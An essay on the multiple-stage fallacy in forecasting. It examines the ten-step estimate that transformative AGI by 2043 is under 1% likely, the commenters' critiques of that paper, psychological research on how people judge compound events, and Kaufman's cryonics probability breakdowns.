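A forecaster can estimate each step's probability correctly, given the earlier steps, and still get an answer that is too low, because the outcome may not need every step. The commuter's product, for instance, left out the evenings when the bus plan fails but a fast train still gets her home by six.

Suppose that completing every step guarantees the outcome. Then

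P(outcome) = P(all steps occur) + P(some step fails) × P(outcome | some step fails)

The second term can't be negative, so the product of the steps is a *lower bound*, a figure that the true probability can't fall below. The two are equal only if the outcome never happens without every step. (If the steps are required but don't guarantee the outcome, the product is an upper bound instead. Buying a ticket is a required step towards winning a lottery, and most people who take it lose.)

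If a chain comes to 0.4%, that figure is only a lower bound, and the true probability could be 0.5% or 50%. A forecaster can acknowledge this, as Joe Carlsmith has done for his six-premise estimate of AI takeover risk. If she offers the figure as her best estimate, she is also claiming that the probability of reaching the outcome by other routes is close to zero, and she needs a separate argument for that.

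### Ten steps to transformative AI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made this further claim in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks. The contest defined *transformative* AGI, roughly, as AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI that does most human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. This excludes a superhuman AI that costs too much to run, as well as a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities.

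They listed ten events that had to happen by 2043 and gave each a probability conditional on the ones before it.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
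| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The title puts an upper limit on the probability, but the product is a lower bound. The title is right only if all the other routes together add less than 0.6 percentage points. The chain fails in 99.6% of futures, so transformative AGI would have to arrive in fewer than about 1 in 170 of those.

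### The authors' defence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They wrote that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and that theirs would be unfair if it overlooked parallel routes or used marginal probabilities where conditional ones belong. They denied that it did either.

They could answer the second charge by pointing to estimates they had adjusted. They assumed that a world on track for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does, and said their 46% estimate for chips and power would otherwise have been considerably lower. They also assumed that such a world would face more danger from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, though less from natural ones, so some of the conditioning lowered the probabilities of later steps.

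They answered the first charge by saying that they had kept the steps generic. "People invent algorithms" covers any algorithm, whoever invents it and however it works, so a surprising new approach to AI would still pass through this step. They admitted to one narrow assumption, that AI in 2043 will almost certainly run on electrically powered semiconductor chips from expensive factories. Keeping steps generic is a sound way to protect a chain, because a step that covers many routes leaves fewer outside it. But it doesn't help if a success somewhere else makes the whole step unnecessary.

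They also stressed how demanding their definition of transformative AGI was. They expected "stunning advancements" in AI over the next 20 years, and thought expensive or uneven AGI was much more likely than transformative AGI. A reader who finds 0.4% absurd may be thinking of a less demanding event.

Finally, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked critics to supply their own probabilities, and predicted that few would get above 10%. That was a safe prediction, since even ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%. Critics can raise a probability they think is too low, but to include a route that bypasses the listed steps, they have to change the framework, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also invited people to do.

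### Events that speed progress up

In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter noticed that the last five steps all concern events that could push the world off track, and that the list has none that could push it back on. The commenter called the missing events "rerailments" and suggested three: an international race to build AGI, like the space race; a superintelligent but expensive AGI that makes the scientific breakthroughs needed for a cheap one; and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI.

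The commenter's calculation has three parts. The first five steps multiply to about 1%, which is the chance of being on track if nothing extreme happens. The last five multiply to 38%, the chance that nothing then derails progress. If each of the three favourable events has a 5% chance of rescuing a world that is off track, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Adding the two ways of getting there gives

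0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14 = 14%

which is more than 30 times the original answer. With a 1% chance for each event, the total is still about 3%.

Nearly all of the 14% comes from the second term, so setting the chance of being on track to zero, which discards the first five steps, would barely change the answer. Favourable and unfavourable events have such different effects because far more worlds are off track than on track. The five possible derailments together remove 62% of the on-track worlds but lower the probability by only 0.7 percentage points, while an event that rescues one off-track world in a hundred raises it by a full point. A forecaster who thinks an outcome is very unlikely should therefore worry more about overlooking events that could help it than about overlooking those that could hinder it.

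The same event can make the outcome more likely or less likely. Another commenter thought that a war between great powers, perhaps over Taiwan, where companies make many of the world's advanced chips, could make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. This commenter guessed a 20% chance that an invasion would have this effect, and a higher chance if the war began by about 2030. In the paper's chain, war can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged.

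Sanders accepted the main point about rerailments. He replied that the paper had not explicitly given these scenarios any probability, and that "if you do, you end up with much higher numbers". He called giving them some probability very reasonable.

How much higher depends on whether a 5% chance of rescue is plausible. As the commenter who proposed that figure recognized, if being on track is as unlikely as the paper claims, the 2043 deadline will probably be missed by decades if it is missed at all, and a race or a boom that might make up a three-year delay would not make up a thirty-year one.

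Forecasts for later dates offer a way to test this. The paper puts transformative AGI at 41% by 2100, and Sanders guessed, without much thought, about 3% by 2053. On those figures, 2.6% of futures miss the deadline by ten years or less. Suppose the three favourable events have the same 14% chance of occurring but can bring the date forward by at most ten years. AGI then meets the deadline in at most 14% of that 2.6%, which raises the total from 0.4% to about 0.8%, and the claim in the paper's title still holds. If the events could have this effect in any future where AGI would otherwise arrive by 2100, the total would be about 6%. It reaches 14% only if they are equally effective in futures where AGI would not otherwise have arrived this century.

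So 14% is hard to reconcile with the paper's picture of AI progress. But someone who rejects that picture, and thinks the deadline would be narrowly missed in many scenarios, can't use this test to dismiss the objection. The later forecasts may also be too low if they leave out favourable events in the same way. Adding an international race to the estimate could also count it twice. A race would be one of the most likely reasons for a massive expansion of chip production, so the 46% for that step may already include it.

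The commenter wanted to know whether the answer was 3%, 30% or 60%, and didn't much care whether it was below 1% or around 3%. The larger differences depend mainly on the first five steps, which the commenter saw as parts of a single trend. Better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better control of robots tend to come together, and chips and power both contribute to the trend and benefit from it.

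### When one step can make up for another

A different critic objected that the steps trade off against each other. Suppose a student sits five exam papers and passes if her average is above 60. Her marks are independent, and each follows the same bell curve centred on 60. Her chance of beating 60 on every paper is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. But her chance of passing is 50%, because a good mark on one paper can make up for a bad mark on another.

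The conditional probabilities here are all correct. She has a 50% chance of beating 60 on each paper, however well she did on the earlier ones, so her chance of beating it on all five is 3%. The mistake is to treat beating 60 on every paper as a requirement. The critic made this point with five bell curves, and added that appealing to conditional probabilities doesn't answer it.

AI development has many trade-offs of this kind. A better algorithm needs fewer chips to do the same work. A more capable AI can manage with clumsier robots than a weaker one, which would need better robots than anyone has built. In the critic's view, a delay in any one of these areas makes transformative AGI harder but not impossible, so a forecaster should add up the advantages and setbacks and judge whether the total is enough.

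Sanders replied that the paper already does this in the step where it matters most. The 16% for running costs is an average over a wide range of possible computing needs. The authors thought that matching a human brain might take 10^20 to 10^21 arithmetic operations a second, but allowed early AGIs to need anything from 10^16 to 10^25. The possibility of an unexpectedly efficient algorithm therefore already raises the paper's estimate. The critic had acknowledged this in a correction, but still asked what the separate steps for algorithms and learning were supposed to add.

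Sanders argued that today's robots are not good enough for most physical jobs, even with a human-level mind controlling them. He noted that plenty of people around the world would gladly operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, but companies hardly ever hire them. This is a good argument that robots have to improve, but it doesn't show how much they have to improve if the AI controlling them is much better than a human operator.

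A third commenter doubted that two of the steps, learning faster than humans and the massive expansion of chips and power, were necessary. Removing both raises the product from 0.4% to 2.2%. Sanders answered that he could not be 100% sure of either, and that leaving a step out amounts to giving it 100%. But an uncertain step may also be unnecessary. If an AGI could do without a massive expansion of chip production, the chance that the expansion happens does not matter. That row should give the chance that the world has *enough* chips for whatever algorithms it has by then, which could be far above 46%.

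### Order in time and order in logic

The commenter who proposed rerailments also thought the paper mixed up two ways of ordering its steps. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the rare cases where they do, they probably finish just before the deadline. That leaves hardly any time for a war or a pandemic to interrupt them, so a 62% chance of derailment looks far too high.

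Sanders replied that the derailments come before transformative AGI, because once the first five steps have happened, transformative AGI already exists and nothing can derail it. He then restated the chain as two probabilities: that of developing transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and that of a derailment in a world that is otherwise on track.

This makes the calculation coherent. A pandemic in 2028 can prevent an AGI that would have arrived in 2042. But a forecaster must then apply the same condition throughout, and the commenter thought the paper had not. Its estimate of the danger from engineered pandemics, for instance, relied on AGI already existing. Sanders defended this by saying that ordinary AGI would probably arrive well before transformative AGI.

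The likelihood of strict regulation depends on how the condition is worded. If the first five steps *have happened*, strict regulation is unlikely, because it would have slowed them down. If they are *on track to happen*, strict regulation may be more likely than it is today, since governments would be watching AI become more powerful every year. Each reading supports a reasonable inference. The commenter used the first to argue that the paper's chance of derailment was too high, and the authors used the second to raise it.

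The estimate for war is a clearer case of poor conditioning. The commenter thought a 30% chance of derailment was fair if chip production stayed concentrated in Taiwan, but not if it had already expanded massively, as the fifth step requires. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might depend too much on where companies make chips today.

None of this changes the answer much, and the first five steps and the missing routes matter far more. Raising the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 90% gives a product of 0.5%. Even if nothing could derail progress, the product would be 1.06%, just above the 1% limit in the paper's title.

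### What progress since 2023 changes

Nobody can score the forecast before 2043. Even then, one result would be a weak test of the 0.4% probability, though the arrival of transformative AGI would be strong evidence against it. In the meantime, readers can ask which of the ten steps now look more likely than they did, and how much each one affects the estimate.

| Steps treated as certain | Product of the rest |
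|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms | 0.7% |
| Algorithms and learning | 1.7% |
| Algorithms, learning and running costs | 10% |
| Those three and robots | 17% |
| Those four, chips and power | 38% |

AI systems in late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, especially at software, mathematics and research, so 60% for the algorithms now looks low. But raising that step alone to 100% would less than double the product. The paper predicted dramatic progress towards AI that was clever but expensive or uneven, so impressive results on mental tasks don't refute it.

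The learning step depends on how much an AI needs slow feedback from the real world. A critic argued that developers can speed up learning by running tens of thousands of copies of an AI in parallel. Sanders replied that this may not help when the AI has to learn from the real world. He pointed to self-driving cars, which in 2023 were still taking much longer than teenagers to learn to drive. An AI can play a million games against itself overnight, but it can't teach a million children to swim, and he struggled to imagine trial and error on that scale producing the world's best swimming instructor. The learning step also depends on how much time is left. An AGI that arrives in 2038 has about five years to learn nearly every job, whereas one that arrived in 2028 would have fifteen. Rapid progress on the first step should therefore make the second more likely.

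Self-driving also offers some evidence on running costs, the most important step in the table. The critic estimated that self-driving cars use about 10^14 operations a second. If driving takes 1% of a human brain, it should need at least 10,000 times as much by the paper's figures. Sanders called the argument excellent and said that perhaps the authors should revise their view, but he was reluctant because the cars of 2023 coped badly with unfamiliar places. A car that drove well in any city on similar hardware would remove most of his reason for reluctance. Sanders estimated that lowering the brain figure by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the running-cost step, which would raise the product to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

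The forecast's steps for robots and chips both require mass production. A robot prototype that can do a job, or a working chip design, isn't enough until factories can make the product cheaply and in sufficient numbers. The forecast's probabilities for these two steps multiply to 28%, so even if an AI were brilliant, quick to learn and cheap to run, industry would still have a lot of work to do.

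That is also where the route through AI research matters most. If AI takes over research and engineering, it could improve algorithms, chips and robots together, and the five steps would no longer be separate. Sanders agreed that the rate at which AI improves itself was probably the biggest point of disagreement. He suspected that whatever AI was still bad at would keep slowing progress, and that free labour would only make capital the bottleneck. AI companies could already hire millions of clever people and don't. One critic replied that a human-level AI at a human wage would still be worth three or four employees, since it could work around the clock, and that companies could copy it at will. AI's growing role in research since 2023 makes this route more plausible than it was when the paper appeared, but how much more depends on whether Sanders is right about the bottlenecks.

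### When the other routes are small

In many chains, the missing routes hardly matter. A scheduled flight can't arrive without fuel, and in Jeff Kaufman's example of a company estimating how many visitors become customers, nobody buys without going through the checkout. Even in Silver's chain, which left out the chance that Trump would win the nomination without a first-ballot majority, the missing route made up only a fifth of Trump's chance on the prediction markets.

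Some steps in the 2043 paper also can't be bypassed. If running costs stay above $25 an hour, the AI isn't transformative by the paper's definition, however capable it is. That step is also the most likely to fail. If the failure of one step doesn't affect the others, exactly one of the ten fails in about 4% of futures. In half of those, the failed step is running costs, so no other route could lead to transformative AI. If other routes succeeded in all the rest, the total probability of transformative AI would be about 2.5%.

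Leaving out other routes also causes a larger relative error when the chain's product is small. Suppose that an outcome still happens in 5% of the cases where the chain fails. If the product is 60%, the full probability is 62%, which is only slightly higher. If the product is 0.4%, the full probability is 5.4%, more than 13 times as high. Forecasters therefore have the most reason to look for other routes when the product is tiny.

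She shouldn't make up a list of rescues and give each one 5%, though. Twenty independent rescues at 5% each would give any failed plan a 64% chance of success. A safer method is to suppose that each step in turn has failed, and ask why it failed and how the outcome could still happen. If companies don't make cheap robots, the AI might be good enough to use expensive ones sparingly. If running costs don't fall below $25 an hour, there is no other route to the outcome, so she can leave that step as it is.

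## Do people judge compound events too likely or too unlikely?

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people overestimate the chance of several things all happening. Yudkowsky complains that breaking an outcome into stages makes this chance look too small. Both can be right because they concern different numbers. In most of the experiments, people gave *direct estimates*, judging the whole combination at once without multiplying anything. The multiple-stage fallacy is about product estimates, which come from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. A forecaster's direct estimate can be higher than the product of her own numbers for the steps, even when that product is lower than the true probability.

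### Linda and the forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, a bright, outspoken single woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 in 100 are feminist bank tellers.

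A combination of events can never be more probable than any one of the events in it. This is the *conjunction rule*, and people who break it commit the conjunction fallacy.

Expertise did little to prevent this mistake. When Tversky and Kahneman put the two statements in a list of eight, 85% of a group of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability still ranked them the wrong way round. Doctors made the same mistake about symptoms. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, they tended to rank partial paralysis with shortness of breath as more likely than partial paralysis alone, because breathlessness is typical of the condition and paralysis is not. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked the combination above the less typical symptom alone on problems like this one.

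Another of their experiments is closer to the forecasts in which people multiply stages. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

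No forecaster contradicted herself, since each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a way a crisis could start that the first group had overlooked. In that case the 0.14% could be the worse estimate. If 0.47% was right for a suspension together with an invasion, the chance of a suspension for any reason was at least 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman described a similar effect in another experiment. Students gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to an earthquake in California causing such a flood. So a direct estimate can also be too low if forecasters haven't thought about how the outcome might happen.

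### Did people misunderstand the question?

Loosemore objected that people may read these questions as they would in conversation, where "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" could mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling out this reading. When students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When the plain statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still favored the feminist bank teller. When students chose which statement to bet on for $10, with no mention of probability, 56% bet on the feminist bank teller.

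The objection doesn't apply to the forecasters. As Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the group that judged the suspension never saw the version with the invasion, so it had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

Some later experimenters used bets, and others added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option. Costello and Watts (2012) reviewed this work in *Surprisingly Rational* and found that these precautions reduced the error rate from over 80% to between 10% and 50%.

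Another challenge is that people may reason well about numbers of cases but badly about the probability of a single one. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students made the error of giving the second a higher percentage. When the questions instead asked how many men out of 100, only 25% made this error, and the rate fell to 11% among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Other researchers typically found error rates of 20% to 40% when they asked about frequencies.

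Wording therefore explains much, but not all, of the 85%. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that they had designed their problems to produce the error, so their results don't show how common it is. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

### Seven marbles in a row

A direct estimate can be much too high without breaking the conjunction rule. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance, all seven occur 48% of the time. An estimate of 70% is 22 points too high, but it satisfies the rule because it is below the 90% chance of each step.

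Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, tested such judgements with bets. The first bet paid out if a player drew a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back before the next draw. The second paid out if a player drew a red marble in a single draw from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred the first bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning and the second had a 50% chance. A third bet paid out if a player drew at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, again putting each marble back. Most people preferred the second bet to this one, although the third had a 52% chance of winning.

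These gaps are only two percentage points, so the bets show the direction of the error but not its size. Someone who thought the seven draws had a 51% chance of success would have made the same choice as someone who thought they had an 85% chance.

Asking people for probabilities directly gives a better idea of how large their errors are. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. The correct answer was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%, depending on the spinners. Fewer than half the people consistently gave an answer no higher than the chance that the least likely spinner would stop in the black, and the group as a whole greatly overestimated. Even those who did tended to overestimate the smallest chances.

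Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students watch marbles come out of five coloured boxes. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box and a particular kind from another. On average, these estimates were 17 or 18 percentage points too high, compared with only 3 or 4 points for single draws. In a second experiment, students who had to remember their single-draw estimates overestimated the combinations by 20 points, while those who could see them on the screen overestimated by 8. Having the probability of each step written down therefore brought direct estimates closer to the truth, even though nobody told the students to multiply.

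### Why direct estimates run high

Tversky and Kahneman explained the Linda result by *representativeness*, judging how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. When 88 other students ranked the statements by resemblance instead of probability, 85% put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last.

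A causal link between the parts can have a similar effect. In one question, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from the health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the experimenters asked about one man's heart attack and another man's age, the share fell to 29%.

Representativeness can't explain every case. Costello and Watts cite experiments in which people made the error about imaginary aliens, for whom they had no stereotypes, and about events involving two different people, such as Bob being a bank teller and Linda being a feminist. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of probability judgement, mentions support for a related explanation, in which the error depends on how strongly the evidence supports the combination. For example, Linda's history is good evidence that she is a feminist, whatever her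 job is.

The usual explanation for the marble bets is *anchoring*. People start from the 90% chance of drawing a single red marble and don't adjust it downwards enough. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, showed the same habit in arithmetic. They gave one group of school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little.

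Anchoring also explains why people underrate the chance of at least one success, since they start from the low chance on each try. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, found the same error. They told people to imagine drawing 100 times from a jar of 100 marbles, one of them red, and putting the marble back each time. The chance of drawing the red marble at least once is 63%, but the average answer was 38%. When people instead imagined pressing a button 100 times, with a 1 in 100 chance of a prize on each press, they overestimated the chance of winning.

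The single-try probability is 1% in both versions, so anchoring on it can't by itself explain why people err in opposite directions. Yousif and Keil suggest that people wrongly see the button presses as connected. If each press used up one of 100 tickets and one ticket carried a prize, 100 presses would guarantee a win.

Another possibility is that people average the probabilities of the parts instead of multiplying them. Nilsson and colleagues tested a version in which people add 80% of the lower probability to 20% of the higher one. For steps with chances of 50% and 80%, this gives 56%, while multiplying gives 40%. In the first round of their marble experiment, averaging predicted the answers of 14 of 19 students better than multiplying did. In the second experiment, averaging predicted better for 18 of 21 students who worked from memory, but for only 10 of 20 who could see their own numbers.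 Students may have averaged because multiplying is harder to do in one's head.

People sometimes rate a combination as more likely than either of its parts. Averaging the two parts can't produce this result, because an average is never higher than both of the numbers that go into it. *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, a study of the Linda problem, reports this pattern in about 17% of answers. Tversky and Kahneman found a rate of 48% with a question about a runner, in which a fast second half would help explain a fast mile. Averaging may describe how people combine bare numbers better than how they judge stories.

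Costello and Watts argue that people do reason by the rules of probability, but with random errors. On their account, someone judges how often it rains by counting rainy days in memory, and occasionally mistakes a rainy day for a dry one or a dry day for a rainy one. If she misreads a fraction *d* of the days, an event with a true frequency of P gets an average estimate of

P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d

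With d at 10%, her estimates average 86% for an event that happens 95% of the time and 14% for one that happens 5% of the time. They also vary from one occasion to the next, so if a combination is almost as common as one of its parts, she will sometimes, by chance, rate the combination as more likely than that part.

Costello and Watts tested this by asking 83 people about the weather in Ireland, such as how often a day is cloudy, cold, both, or at least one of the two. The probabilities of "cloudy" and "cold" should add up to the same total as those of "both" and "at least one". If errors are random, their effects on the two totals cancel out. On average, the totals matched to within one point out of 100, although 49% of the answers about combinations broke the conjunction rule. In a second experiment, the totals differed by about four points, a small difference but too large to attribute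 to chance if the answers were independent.

They also found that people with higher noise scores broke the rule more often. But they calculated those scores partly from the estimates for combinations, so anyone who overrates combinations for another reason will also get a higher noise score. Nilsson and colleagues measured noise more directly by asking each question twice, and found almost no link between answering inconsistently and breaking the rule. In their second experiment, the students who broke the rule most often were the most consistent.

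Random error doesn't explain Bar-Hillel's bets either, because it pulls average estimates towards 50% but not past it. The average estimate for the seven-draw bet, which had a 48% chance of winning, would stay below 50%, so most people should still have chosen the simple bet. Random error may explain many small mistakes in judging combinations, but the preference for the seven-draw bet must have another cause, such as anchoring.

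### Three comparisons

When someone claims that people judge compound events too likely or too unlikely, it helps to ask which two numbers they are comparing.

| Comparison | Usual result | When it reveals an error |
|---|---|---|
| A direct estimate with one of its parts | Often higher than the least likely part | Always, if the direct estimate is higher |
| A direct estimate with the product of the same person's numbers for the parts | Usually higher | If the parts are independent, or not dependent enough to explain the gap |
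| That product with what happens | Depends on the steps | If the product is too low or too high over many cases |

The Linda problem compares people's direct estimate of a compound event (Linda is a feminist bank teller) with their estimate of one of its parts (Linda is a bank teller). The compound event can't be more probable than the part, whatever the facts are.

Comparing people's direct estimate for a compound event with the product of their estimates for its parts is less conclusive. In a 1976 study that Nilsson and colleagues describe, the psychologist Robert Wyer asked people how likely someone was to have one attribute, another attribute, and both. Their answers for "both" rose and fell with the product of the other two answers but were systematically higher. Those higher answers could be reasonable, because people who expect the attributes to go together should give a number above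 the product.

The commuter's direct estimate could differ from the product in Wyer's comparison and still be about right. Suppose she gives a punctual bus and a clear road a 70% chance each, which multiply to 49%, but gives the two together a 65% chance. A psychologist who assumed independence would record an error of 16 points. But a punctual bus usually means a clear road, and the true chance of both is 66.5%. Her estimate would break the conjunction rule only if it were above 70%, the chance she gives each event separately.

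The spins and marble draws were independent, so dependence can't explain the errors people made with them. Tversky and Kahneman also reported that earlier researchers had compared direct estimates of P(A and B) with P(B) × P(A|B), which allows for dependence, and had found that the direct estimates were generally still too high.

The multiple-stage fallacy concerns the remaining comparison, between the product of people's estimates for each step and the true probability of the outcome. Few of these experiments were designed to test it, but the marble study offers some evidence. In two of the boxes, 95% of the marbles were solid-coloured and 5% were striped. The students' average estimates for solid marbles were 83% and 82%, which multiply to 68%, while the true chance of drawing a solid marble from both boxes was 90%. Their average estimates for striped marbles were 24% and 27%, which multiply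 to 6%, while the true chance of drawing two striped marbles was 0.25%. The product was therefore too low for likely steps and too high for unlikely ones, even though the same students overrated combinations on average when they judged them directly.

Costello and Watts's formula can produce both patterns. The table uses it with errors in 10% of memories, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Independent steps | True chance that all occur | Average direct estimate | Product of the average step estimates |
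|---|---|---|---|
| 6 at 95% | 74% | 69% | 40% |
| 7 at 90% | 48% | 48% | 25% |
| 3 at 50% | 12.5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 3 at 12.6% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.8% |

The direct estimate is higher than the product in every row, as the psychologists found. For six steps at 95%, both are too low, but the product is much further off because the person multiplying has moved six numbers towards 50% instead of one, and the errors compound. For unlikely steps, the product is more accurate. If three steps each have a true chance of 12.6%, the true chance of the outcome is 0.2%, and multiplying gives 0.8% while the direct estimate is 10%.

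Because there is evidence against the noise account, real direct estimates won't follow this table closely. In Bar-Hillel's experiment, for example, people seem to have rated the seven draws above 48%. Still, people can overrate a combination relative to its parts when they judge it directly and underrate it when they multiply, and the same habit of mind may cause both.

### Why knowing about Linda can make a bad chain convincing

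Suppose a reader who knew about Linda had seen Silver's six stages in August 2015. She might first have thought that 2% was too low for Trump, who was leading the polls. But she had learned that people overestimate the probability of combined events, and Trump seemed to need six things to happen. So she would have attributed her reaction to the conjunction fallacy and accepted the 2%. The sceptics Yudkowsky criticizes invite this response when they add, "But you should avoid the Conjunction Fallacy!"

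The conjunction rule requires only that Trump's chance of passing all six stages be no higher than his chance of passing the hardest one, which Silver put at 50%. Both the 2% estimate and the 11% that bettors gave Trump at the time satisfy the rule, so it gives no reason to accept 2%.

She has also treated the list of stages as extra detail. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" describes a smaller group of women, but if every nominee has to pass the six stages, listing them doesn't describe a smaller set of futures in which Trump is nominated. The probability of his nomination is the same with or without the list. Her direct estimate may be wrong, but not because a detailed story misled her.

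If some of the stages are unnecessary, the conjunction rule weakens the sceptic's argument. "Trump wins the nomination after passing all six stages" is a more detailed claim than "Trump wins the nomination", just as "feminist bank teller" is more detailed than "bank teller". The simpler claim must be at least as probable as the detailed one, so the product of the stage probabilities is only a lower bound on the probability that Trump wins.

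A forecaster who knows the experiments may make a further mistake by lowering the probability she gives each step, just to be safe. People in those experiments overrated combinations because they failed to multiply or didn't adjust far enough. Multiplying already corrects that error, so if she lowers each probability as well, she corrects for it twice.

The Linda problem is still a useful warning when someone tells a vivid story and asks for a direct estimate of its probability. When an analyst describes a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic crisis, the invasion makes the crisis easier to imagine, even though the two events together are less probable than either one alone. This is a reason to distrust a high estimate for a detailed story, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities assigned to the steps in a chain are right.

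## Does breaking a forecast into steps make it more accurate?

Yudkowsky gave the Trump forecast and Kaufman's cryonics estimate as examples of multiplying stages going wrong. Kaufman responded by asking readers for more examples, of both successes and failures.

Businesses often estimate sales with a *conversion funnel*, a list of the steps between visiting a website and buying something. If 30% of visitors look at a product, 20% of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, then 3% of visitors become customers. Kaufman wrote that such estimates do a lot better than guessing the overall rate directly.

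Funnels work under unusually good conditions, though. The company counts how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so it measures conditional probabilities without anyone having to imagine a world where surprising things have happened. Customers can't reach a purchase by any other route, and the company can soon detect a wrong figure from its sales. A forecast about reviving frozen bodies has none of these advantages. Funnels are good evidence that multiplying conditional probabilities works, which nobody disputes, but they don't show that people can guess those probabilities accurately.

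### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

In 2011 Kaufman was deciding whether to sign up for cryonics, which would cost him about $300 a year. People he talked to put the odds of revival anywhere from 1 in 2 to less than 1 in a million, without giving reasons. He estimated that he would pay at most $10,000 a year if revival were certain, so $300 was worth paying only if the chance was at least 3%. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), he listed about 30 things that could go wrong while he was being frozen, kept frozen or revived, and gave each a probability.

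Kaufman explained in a footnote that each probability assumed none of the earlier failures had happened. For example, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics company would go out of business covered only futures in which society doesn't collapse first. He also thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulation of him would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. So Yudkowsky was mistaken about what Kaufman had tried to do when he said Kaufman had multiplied the wrong kind of probability. Kaufman agreed that it is hard to adjust later probabilities enough when imagining that earlier steps have succeeded, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

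Listing the steps let readers correct them one at a time. Kaufman had put the chance that the company would accidentally thaw him at 40%, but he cut it to 5% after a reader pointed out that frozen bodies warm up slowly. That change alone raised his estimated chance of revival by more than half. The list also contained four catch-all entries for "other" problems, a fault that a direct estimate could not have had. In his first version, such entries together gave a 75% chance of failure, which four entries of about 29% each would produce.

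A year later he tried a shorter list of 24 questions on five other people during a bus ride from New York. Each person settled on an answer before anyone shared theirs. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) gives the results, and the third column below is derived from them.

| Person | Chance of revival | Average chance of getting past each step | Chance that current freezing methods preserve too little |
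|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 65% | 98% | 0% |
| Jim | 20% | 94% | 35% |
| Mick | 11% | 91% | 15% |
| Julia | 4% | 88% | 60% |
| Ben | 2% | 85% | 33% |
| Jeff Kaufman | 0.07% | 74% | 95% |

Kelly used the same list as Kaufman and got a probability nearly a thousand times higher. One person's estimates also allow a rough comparison between a short list and a long one. In Kaufman's spreadsheet of cryonics estimates, a LessWrong user called jimrandomh, apparently the Jim on the bus, had got 29% from a list of seven risks. With 24 questions he got 20%, a modest fall, and he may have changed his mind for other reasons.

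Kaufman raised his probability of inadequate freezing to 95% after a neuroscientist wrote on LessWrong that freezing irretrievably destroys details of the connections between brain cells, so it was not a middling number chosen out of caution. Critics answered that even irreparable damage might leave enough traces to work out what the brain had been like. This is a factual dispute about one step, and listing the steps made it easy to find. It doesn't explain all of Kaufman's pessimism. Replacing his 95% with Kelly's 0% makes his final estimate 20 times higher, but still only 1 in 75, which is too low for him to sign up.

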